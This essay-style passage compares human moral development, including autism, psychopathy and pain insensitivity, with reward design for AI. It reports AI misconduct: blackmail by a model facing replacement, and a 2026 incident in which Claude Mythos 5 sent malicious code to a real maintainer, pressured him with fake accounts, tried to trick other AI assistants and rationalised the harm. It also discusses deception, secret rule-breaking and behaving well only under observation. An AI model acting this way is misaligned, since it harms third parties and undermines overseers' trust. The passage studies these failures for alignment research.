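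Their explanation uses a distinction from an earlier paper, *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (Frith and de Vignemont, 2005), between two ways of thinking about someone. We can think of a person as "you", in relation to ourselves, or as "he" or "she", with a life independent of ours. Frith and de Vignemont describe a boy called Bernard who invented complicated games that other children didn't understand, and flew into a rage when they refused to play. He treated them as players in his game and didn't consider what they might want to do instead. Frith and de Vignemont suggest that people with Asperger's syndrome have trouble connecting this self-centred view with their abstract knowledge of people. A person might then be upset by a friend's tears and know a rule against cruelty, but not connect the two.

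The difficulty explaining wrongs in terms of harm fits this doubt. But adults who can't give the usual explanation may still mind the harm, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Autistic people also don't seem to follow rules merely out of deference. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants gave less support to "binding" values, which include loyalty and respect for authority. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that applying rules consistently can protect autistic people when those around them bend the rules for bad reasons. For example, someone who refuses to join colleagues in bullying a new employee helps the victim, even though she may be acting rigidly.

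### What would a better comparison need?

Autistic people and people with psychopathy differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feeling or ability accounts for the moral difference between them. In Klapwijk's study, for example, the callous boys came from a detention centre and a forensic psychiatric unit, and had an average IQ of 95, compared with 107 for the autistic boys. Twelve of the 23 autistic boys took medication, and none of the callous boys did. Many autistic children also get explicit lessons in how to treat people. Felletti goes further in *What Autism Can Tell Us*, arguing that studies of autism can show only how difficulty with perspective-taking affects moral reasoning, not how much shared feeling contributes to it.

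Researchers could learn more by comparing autistic people with high and low callous traits, as Rogers and colleagues did, but with larger groups and questionnaires that don't score an unexpressive face as callousness. They could then test how participants respond to distress that no familiar rule covers. For example, the experimenter could tell a participant that a stranger is quietly miserable after just losing a pointless computer game, and let the participant give up some money to cheer the stranger up.

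A love of order gives no obvious reason to pay. Nichols would expect autistic participants with low callous traits to pay about as often as anyone else, and those with high callous traits to pay less. Kennett could also expect people to pay if they see the stranger's misery as a reason to help. To distinguish her view from Nichols's, researchers could measure how strongly each person's body reacts to the news. If people with almost no reaction helped as much as those with a strong one, that would be better evidence for Kennett's view than any existing comparison.

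## Have artificial agents been given signals of this kind?

Researchers can train a simulated agent many times with a signal set to zero, then repeat the training with the signal switched on. They can't remove a child's response to distress and raise her again for comparison. Simulated agents are far simpler than any child, but they show how a learner behaves when it completely lacks a signal.

### Sharing another agent's hunger

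Capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. Yoshida and Man (2024) simulated this with two agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. At each step, the "possessor" either eats or passes food to the "partner", which can't act. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and then stays hungry until it gets food. If either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

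The possessor gets a reward for keeping its own energy at the right level. Its drive, *D*, measures how far it is from that level, and the reward is positive when *D* falls:

reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after),

where β is a constant. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, set *D* at about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.0 for a hungry one.

The researchers compared four kinds of possessor. One had only its own drive. Another could also see whether the partner was hungry. A third couldn't see this, but its drive included half of the partner's:

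*D* = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The fourth had both the information and the shared drive. Over 20 training runs of each kind, possessors without the shared drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was starving. Possessors with the shared drive kept both agents fed for long periods. Of these, those that couldn't see the partner's hunger passed food indiscriminately, while those that could passed it mainly when the partner needed it.

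Feeding a hungry partner lowers the shared *D* by half of 2.94, or 1.47. Passing food instead of eating it also gives a fed possessor a 10% chance of going hungry, which adds 0.29 to *D* on average. Looking one step ahead, sharing is worthwhile if the partner's drive has a weight above 0.1. With a weight of zero it is never worthwhile, because the partner can't share food in return. This explains why merely seeing the partner's hunger made no difference.

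A version in an open field is more informative because the agents can help each other. Both can move, find food and share it, but an agent that runs low on energy can't move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally immobilise agents too. A selfish agent has some reason to keep its partner alive, since the partner might later rescue it, but agents without a shared drive didn't learn to help. Agents with one carried food to immobilised partners. This counts against the idea that incentives alone will produce considerate behaviour, though selfish agents might learn to trade favours with a different training method or more time.

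### Learning to read hunger

In these experiments, the possessor received an exact measure of its partner's hunger. The 2025 paper also tested whether an agent could learn to infer this. Each agent displayed its energy level as a set of five numbers, a crude facial expression. The possessor first learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner. The table shows how many steps the two agents survived on average in a version where the possessor had to carry food along a short track.

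| What the possessor had | After practising on itself | Without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's decoded state as information only | 342 | 295 |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Skill at reading the partner barely helped agents that lacked the shared drive. Among agents that had the drive, practice at reading the partner more than doubled survival, although results varied widely between runs. Agents with the drive did surprisingly well without practice, perhaps because even an inaccurate reading changes when the partner gets hungrier. Yoshida and Man say they need further experiments to explain this.

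Like the learner that simulation theorists describe, the agents understand another agent's hunger through their own. But this works only because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way, so an AI with no hunger and no face could not learn to read people this way.

The designers also put the partner's welfare directly into the reward, so the experiments can't show that concern arises from anything simpler. In terms of Byrnes's argument about fading, the partner's distress keeps producing a real punishment, so the agent has no reason to unlearn its response. The agents also had easier choices than people do, because they couldn't look away from a hungry partner and had no enemies.

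Other researchers have made an agent's reward depend on what other agents earn. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained groups of agents to collect apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted river. Agents with selfish rewards mostly left the river dirty. When agents also lost reward for earning more than others, a crude form of guilt, groups learned to keep the river clean. But this guilt is a dislike of inequality, so it would also disappear if everyone had nothing.

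### Robots with something to lose

The roboticist Minoru Asada proposed in 2019 that robots should have an artificial sense of pain, so that they might learn to recognise pain in others and eventually develop empathy and morality. Researchers in Osaka have built a childlike robot head that can wince when someone strikes its touch-sensitive skin. This is only the first step in Asada's proposal, since a robot can react to being struck without caring when someone else is hurt.

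In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man, argued that AI that can recognise feelings but not share them could behave like a sociopath. They proposed giving artificial agents vulnerable bodies as well as empathy. The open-field agents are a simulated version of this idea, because an agent that neglects its energy becomes less able to look after itself. No physical robot appears to have come to care about others through artificial pain or vulnerability. Evidence from people who have never felt pain gives some reason to doubt that a robot would need pain in particular to do so.

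### Making "self" and "other" more alike

Another approach changes how a language model represents itself and others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method inspired by research on empathy. The researchers gave a model pairs of similar prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, measured the difference in the internal activity they produced, and adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

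The researchers tested three models, training each five times and giving each trained version 250 deception tests. In the main scenario, a man called Bob wants to steal something and asks the model which of two rooms holds the more expensive object. The researchers have told the model it wants to keep that object, so sending Bob to the wrong room counts as deception.

Before the training, the smallest model deceived Bob in 73.6% of tests and the two larger ones in all of them. Afterwards the rates were 17.2%, 9.3% and 2.7%.

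These are large changes, but it isn't clear that the models became more honest. If a model confuses "where should Bob go?" with "where should I go?", it will name the room with the expensive object even if it has no concern for the truth. Researchers can check for this confusion by asking questions whose correct answers differ for the model and the other person. The test is also a poor measure of caring, since most people would think it fine to mislead a burglar.

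Byrnes's objections to empathy by default apply here too. An assistant has to remember that the user is allergic to nuts and it isn't, so later training is likely to separate its representations of itself and the user again. Overlap can also only extend values that the model already has. A child's own pain is bad for her from birth, which gives her a value to extend to others, but a language model has no inborn pain to give it such a value.

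### Moral knowledge without inborn feelings

Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, including novels, quarrels, court reports and moral philosophy. At this stage they are much like Prinz's Mary, who reads the great moral philosophers without having any moral feelings. Developers then train them to act as helpful assistants, partly by rewarding good answers.

Models learn to give good moral verdicts. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni, who had earlier tested the 109 offenders, and colleagues, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a model much weaker than today's. Participants who didn't know the source rated the model's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. But the model could have learned to give such answers from the many good moral arguments in text. The study also tested only judgment,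 not concern or conduct.

Models also learn something that functions a little like emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They found a characteristic pattern for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity for that emotion and subtracting the average for all of them. They could then look for a pattern such as "desperate" in other situations, or strengthen it artificially.

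Changing these patterns changed the model's behavior. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model played a company's email assistant. It discovered that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. With the patterns unchanged, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Some emotion-like signals therefore make a model more ruthless rather than kinder.

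The study is also relevant to Millidge's claim that a learner will naturally represent its own experiences and other people's in similar ways. Sonnet 4.5 used nearly unrelated patterns for the speaker's emotions and the other participant's, but it used the same "speaker" pattern whether the speaker was its own character or a human user. It seems to reuse its concepts of emotion for everyone while keeping track of who has each emotion, which is what Byrnes would expect of a capable learner.

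Most of the model's emotional patterns and preferences were present before its training as an assistant. The main exception was that the finished model had a weaker preference for unsafe and harmful tasks. The model may thus have learned what people feel from text, and acquired its aversion to wrongdoing more from later training. However, its preferences were measured by asking it to choose between activities, so they might not predict what it would do.

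Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. They also found only patterns that come and go with the text, not a lasting emotional state. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether we can learn about biological brains from such findings.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

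In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue.

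After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section containing the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than information about harm. This recalls Blair's view that, for people with psychopathy, a rule against hitting is just another rule. But a prohibition in capital letters is hard to miss, while a model working on a long task may not connect scattered facts about a maintainer with what it is about to do.

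### How far does the likeness to psychopathy go?

Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and then acted against it, which resembles the claimed pattern in psychopathy of knowing right from wrong but not caring. It also recognised the harm more reliably when someone raised the question, much as psychopathic offenders' brains responded almost normally when researchers told them to empathise.

Mythos 5's excuses fit the comparison less well. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Less capable Anthropic models used them less, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

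Someone who doesn't mind hurting people has little need to pretend that nobody will get hurt. In this respect Mythos 5 was more like an ordinary person who wants to do something wrong and finds a reason why it is fine. But its training may have taught it to write reassuring reasons without giving harm any real weight. The models' written reasoning may also not reliably show why they act. In many of the attacks by the models tested, their reasoning didn't mention real-world harm.

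Mythos 5's apparent motive also differed. People with psychopathic traits often exploit others for their own benefit, and some say they enjoy cruelty. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably just trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Psychopathy also affects behavior in many parts of life, whereas these experiments covered only cybersecurity challenges.

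A lack of inborn feelings can't fully explain the attacks either, because other language models also lack them but behaved very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
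| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate concern for the victim. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the better reason that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

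XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Offenders who hope for release present a similar problem, because good behavior under observation is weak evidence of concern for others. With people, researchers can compare what someone gives in private with what they give in front of an audience. A similar comparison for a language model would require a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

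## What would a minimal reward design for AI contain?

Suppose an engineer is writing the reward function for a new AI, the code that scores what happens and so shapes what the AI comes to want. She wants the AI to care about people, but each term she adds is another she could get wrong. The human cases provide reasonable evidence about some terms and almost none about others.

### Six candidate terms

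A minimal reward design can probably leave out bodily pain, because pain mainly teaches people to protect their bodies and a program in a data centre has no body. People who have never felt pain can still recognise it in other people's faces, and one of them, Kim, who also lacks touch, has kept friends since high school. But they have all suffered in other ways, so their cases don't show that an AI could do without every unpleasant signal.

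The detection of other minds is harder to leave out. Blindness, anosmia and Kim's condition each remove some of the ways people notice one another, but nobody in these studies lacked all of them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in every field), Byrnes suggests that the brain's detector for people learns only while somebody is physically present. At other times it keeps working but doesn't change, so people don't unlearn compassion for those they can't see. Byrnes imagines that a supernatural being will give Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. He has never met an alien and nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant.

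Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits are the best evidence for including a response to others' distress. The engineer still has to decide what counts as distress. If the AI loses reward whenever it sees tears, it can raise its score by forcing people to smile or altering them so that they can't cry. Byrnes therefore thinks the reward must depend on what the AI is thinking, not only on what people can see from outside. An AI that loses reward only when caught will learn that it can break rules in secret without losing reward.

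The evidence on pleasure in others' welfare is weaker, because the findings about laughter and about enjoying kindness don't separate this pleasure from the response to distress. A better argument for including it doesn't depend on human cases. If the reward function only penalises suffering, a world with no people in it gets the best possible score.

Autism is the condition most relevant to whether an AI needs a reward for approval. The donation experiments suggest that people can behave well without an audience to impress, but they don't show that an AI would learn to behave well without any approval.

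None of the six conditions removes curiosity. Psychopathy hints indirectly that curiosity doesn't produce concern for others, since many people with psychopathy learn and plan well without coming to care about anyone else. Byrnes goes further and says a curiosity drive makes an AI's motives worse. Presumably a curious AI with no concern for people would discover more ways to get what it wants.

| Candidate term | Most relevant human cases | Strength of evidence | What the cases suggest |
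|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily pain | Insensitivity to pain; Kim | Moderate | Close relationships don't require it |
| Detection of other minds | Blindness; anosmia; Kim | Good for single senses, none for the whole system | No one sense is essential |
| Response to others' distress | Psychopathy; callous-unemotional traits | Moderate | Weak response and weak concern tend to go together |
| Pleasure in others' welfare | Callous-unemotional traits; psychopathic traits | Weak | May matter, but hard to separate from response to distress |
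| Approval | Autism | Weak | Good conduct doesn't require an audience; role in learning unknown |
| Curiosity | None directly; psychopathy indirectly | Very weak | Probably doesn't produce concern by itself |

### What Byrnes would keep

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what reward function he would suggest if someone had already built an AI that learns as the human brain does and asked him for one. He assumes that by default the AI would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats whenever this serves its goals. Of the four social rewards in his theory, he would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them.

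Leaving out spite would be simple in Byrnes's formula, because the engineer could fix the friend-or-enemy setting to always be positive. Byrnes isn't worried that an AI without spite would let bullies win, since it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

He does worry that leaving out an emotion could make the AI worse at reading people. In his theory, people understand another's feeling partly by briefly simulating it, and an AI that has never had the feeling may be unable to do this. He considers including a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. The studies of pain insensitivity are somewhat reassuring, but an AI without spite might miss a grudge that nobody expresses, much as the patients underestimated the pain of accident victims who didn't express it.

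Byrnes would not give an AI Sympathy Reward alone, because a powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce displeasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Their objections wouldn't stop it. Suppose ordinary life gives a person 1 unit of pleasure a day, a permanent heroin drip gives 5, and the day they struggle against being strapped down counts as −10. Three days later, their total is 5, compared with 4 for the same four days of ordinary life, and the gap grows every day after that. The AI counts how bad the struggle feels but gives no weight to the person's refusal.

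Byrnes thinks Approval Reward makes people take pride in being honest and helpful, follow norms and respect what others want. No human case tests whether sympathy would be dangerous without it. Many autistic people may have ordinary sympathy and a weaker desire for approval, and nothing suggests that they override other people's wishes. But this doesn't show that sympathy alone is safe, because they would still have some desire for approval, and nobody has the kind of power that worries Byrnes.

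Even with both rewards, the engineer would have to get the balance right. Byrnes argues that a workable balance should exist. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. This isn't guaranteed, since sympathy might take over as soon as it is strong enough to matter. The right strength could also change as the AI becomes more powerful, and Byrnes admits that nobody knows what it should be.

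Byrnes's full list also has more than two signals. He would probably reward the AI for paying attention to people, and he wants it to dislike being confused. An AI that wants a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes hopes the dislike of confusion will lead to real honesty. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and then to feel proud of being one. In the same way, an AI that hates confusion might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being like them.

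Byrnes thinks curiosity alone makes an AI more dangerous, but he wants something close to it combined with Approval Reward. His evidence is mostly introspection. He thinks this combination made him scrupulous about honesty. None of the studies of atypical development tests this idea.

### Three ways it could fail

Even a faithful copy of these drives could make an AI care about the wrong things. People's innate detectors reliably make them care about their families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI could end up as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AI to respond only to people and rely on them to want animals treated well. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, so animals would have little protection when it does.

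Kindness might also hold only between equals. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. A vastly more capable AI could tell lies that nobody could detect, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. But he points out that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. He also dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that pride in one's own honesty can survive a large difference in power, but won't automatically.

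The experiments on private giving support Byrnes a little, but the participants had no unusual power over anyone. Parents do, and *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* suggests that evolution has solved the problem in their case, though not reliably, since many parents neglect or abuse their children. If parents are kind to babies mainly because of a special drive to love their own children, the best human example of care for the powerless depends on something Byrnes leaves out. He sees no need to copy love because he thinks it works on much the same principles as the two rewards he keeps.

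The last danger is that the AI's values drift. An AI that wants more pleasure in the world but also respects social norms might gradually change the norms until they permit what it wants. Byrnes raises this worry and answers that an intelligent AI would notice the drift and could decide to stop. To prevent drift, the engineer could permanently fix some values, such as the belief that torture is wrong. But then the AI could never improve morally, and the fixed values might stop making sense as technology and knowledge changed. If the engineer instead keeps updating the AI's values from a reward signal, the AI will eventually find situations where the signal rewards the wrong thing. Byrnes leans towards leaving values open to change, as they are in people, and trusting the AI to protect the ones it cares about.

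### Could the list be shorter?

Shard theory suggests that the engineer should worry less about the list of rewards and more about the AI's experiences. If a friend's smile is enough to start a "friendship-shard", as CHAI describes, then a few crude rewards might produce good values if the AI earns them in the right situations early on. Byrnes's objection that borrowed concern fades applies to this design. One answer is that an AI which already cares about people could avoid experiences that would stop it caring, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction. But an AI with bad early values could protect those in the same way. The simulated agents also never learned to rescue each other without a shared drive, which is another reason to doubt that ordinary incentives are enough.

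Jacob Cannell proposes an even simpler target in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect the future:

empowerment = max I(actions; future state),

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions carry about what happens next, and the maximum is over all the ways it could choose its actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Someone who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in one room has none.

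Cannell argues that curiosity, fun and the desire for status all serve empowerment, and that an AI could therefore help people without knowing their values by increasing their empowerment. Money, health and knowledge are useful for almost any goal. In one experiment Cannell describes, an artificial assistant learned to open doors for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted. But when it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering an area because that area offered fewer options.

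An AI of this kind might want people to save money and never spend it, or want to turn them into people who care only about power. Cannell replies that the AI could get rich on their behalf more easily than it could brainwash them, and that a learned model of human values could cover their short-term wishes. But that model is an extra term, and it brings back the problem of specifying what people value. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes adds that nobody has found a precise way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. In the rooms example, a person the AI has tricked into wanting a different room still has 3 bits.

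Cannell also makes an exception for sexual attraction and for empathy, love and altruism, which he thinks evolved to align people with their families and allies. So even on his account, curiosity and a desire for power aren't enough to make an AI kind. Its designers have to reward it for other people's empowerment instead of its own.

Potham and Harms (2025) would train an AI for one purpose, to empower certain people to guide, correct and control it. According to a summary of an interview with Harms by Wilbin, the AI would have no moral values. No human case resembles this, since everyone in these studies had wishes of their own. Such an AI would do no more good than the people in charge of it wanted. Harms admits that he can't define manipulation. For now, he would penalise the AI for changing people's values in any way, even by discussing the history of philosophy with them.

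A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay suggests another design without social drives, an AI so averse to risk that it would rather take a small, certain payment than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objects that such an AI would also prefer giving flattering advice that people are certain to accept over honest advice they might reject.

### Or much longer?

Critics of shard theory who draw on behaviour genetics point to inherited differences in dozens of values, including tastes in food, attitudes to parenting and religious belief. If each of these came from its own drive, two or three rewards would reproduce human motivation very poorly. But one drive can influence many values, so the inherited differences don't require a separate drive for each value.

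Byrnes agrees that people have many social drives, and suggests separate brain circuits for play, loneliness, lust and the wish to feel feared, among others. He sees almost no use for these drives in an AI. The human cases can't show whether he is right, because none of the six conditions is known to remove any of them completely. An engineer would also want to leave some drives out, since enjoying being feared would make an AI more dangerous as well as more human.

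### What single losses can't show

People can do without sight, without smell or without pain, but it doesn't generally follow that an AI can do without all three, because one signal may be making up for the loss of another. Kim does show, however, that a person can lack several signals at once.

Six terms that can each be present or absent make 2⁶ = 64 possible designs. Even if six human conditions each cleanly removed a different term, they and ordinary development would together test only seven of those designs. The other 57 all have four terms or fewer, and these matter most in a search for a minimal set. Results from one design don't carry over neatly to another, because an extra term can do harm. For example, sympathy without approval might be more dangerous than having neither. Researchers could train simulated agents on all 64 designs and compare them.

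People who lack one signal still have everything else that humans normally have, including a body, years of dependence on adults, and a society that already has moral rules. *Alignment is social* (2025) argues that human societies get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others, and that AI researchers have paid too little attention to how. If people behave well largely because of neighbours, laws and gossip, an AI with a perfect copy of human drives might still turn out badly without them. Children also learn to share while they are weaker than the adults who insist on it, and a powerful AI might never be in that position.

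Byrnes accepts that an AI won't grow up in a human body, in human culture or at human speed. In place of a childhood, he suggests having it watch many videos of people and then talk with people who say "great!" when it solves their problems. Unlike the parents of teenagers, its developers could choose whom it admires. But this is only a sketch, and no human case shows that such a limited upbringing would be enough for moral learning.

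### Could a half-right copy be worse than none?

Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* describes people with a built-in love of ants. They take deep satisfaction in spearing an anteater, at some risk to themselves. When the ants later start dying for no obvious reason, they don't know what to do, or whether to do anything. Their drive makes them hate one visible threat to ants without giving them a general concern for ants' welfare.

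An AI with no feelings about people might kill those who were in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and miserable. A faulty copy of human drives could give it that reason, because a single wrong sign in Byrnes's formula turns sympathy into pleasure at suffering. Fixing the friend setting at a positive value is meant to prevent this, but a programming mistake or later changes to the AI could undo it. Sympathy without approval would be a milder failure, since the people on heroin drips would feel good.

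Some people worry about publishing instructions for building human social instincts, in case a careless developer copies only part of them. Byrnes replies that developers will probably give AI motives with some distorted relation to human values anyway, and that better understanding would give them more control over the result. This is a reasonable argument for studying social drives, but a much weaker one for installing them before anyone can test whether the copies work.

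### Models that learn from human text first

Byrnes's plan is for a hypothetical AI that learns mainly from rewards. Language models learn concepts of people, distress and promises from human writing before anyone rewards them, so their developers may not need a separate reward term for detecting other minds. They also absorb a good deal of human culture from text, which makes the missing upbringing less of a problem for them than for an AI that starts from nothing.

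*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that AI models may also get some motivation from simulating people. People constantly simulate what others want, and often enjoy satisfying even a stranger's wishes. If simulating people brings a weak drive to please them, models that get better at following instructions might also become better aligned. Psychopathy is a reason for caution, since many people with it can work out what others want and use this to exploit them. Mythos 5 was similarly able to say that its attack would harm a real person, but attacked anyway.

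Approval is the candidate term closest to current practice, because developers often reward a model for answers that people rate highly. But the rating depends on what the rater sees, not on the model's estimate of what the rater feels. This rewards the model for seeming helpful and honest, whether or not it is, which is the problem Byrnes expects with an AI whose goal is simply to get someone's approval.

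It may also be unnecessary to copy human drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to do something dangerous. The essay concedes that this leaves some risks, such as an AI that finds harmful plans its rules allow, or one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. If the argument is right, developers could judge a reward by how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm, even if children don't learn from any similar reward.
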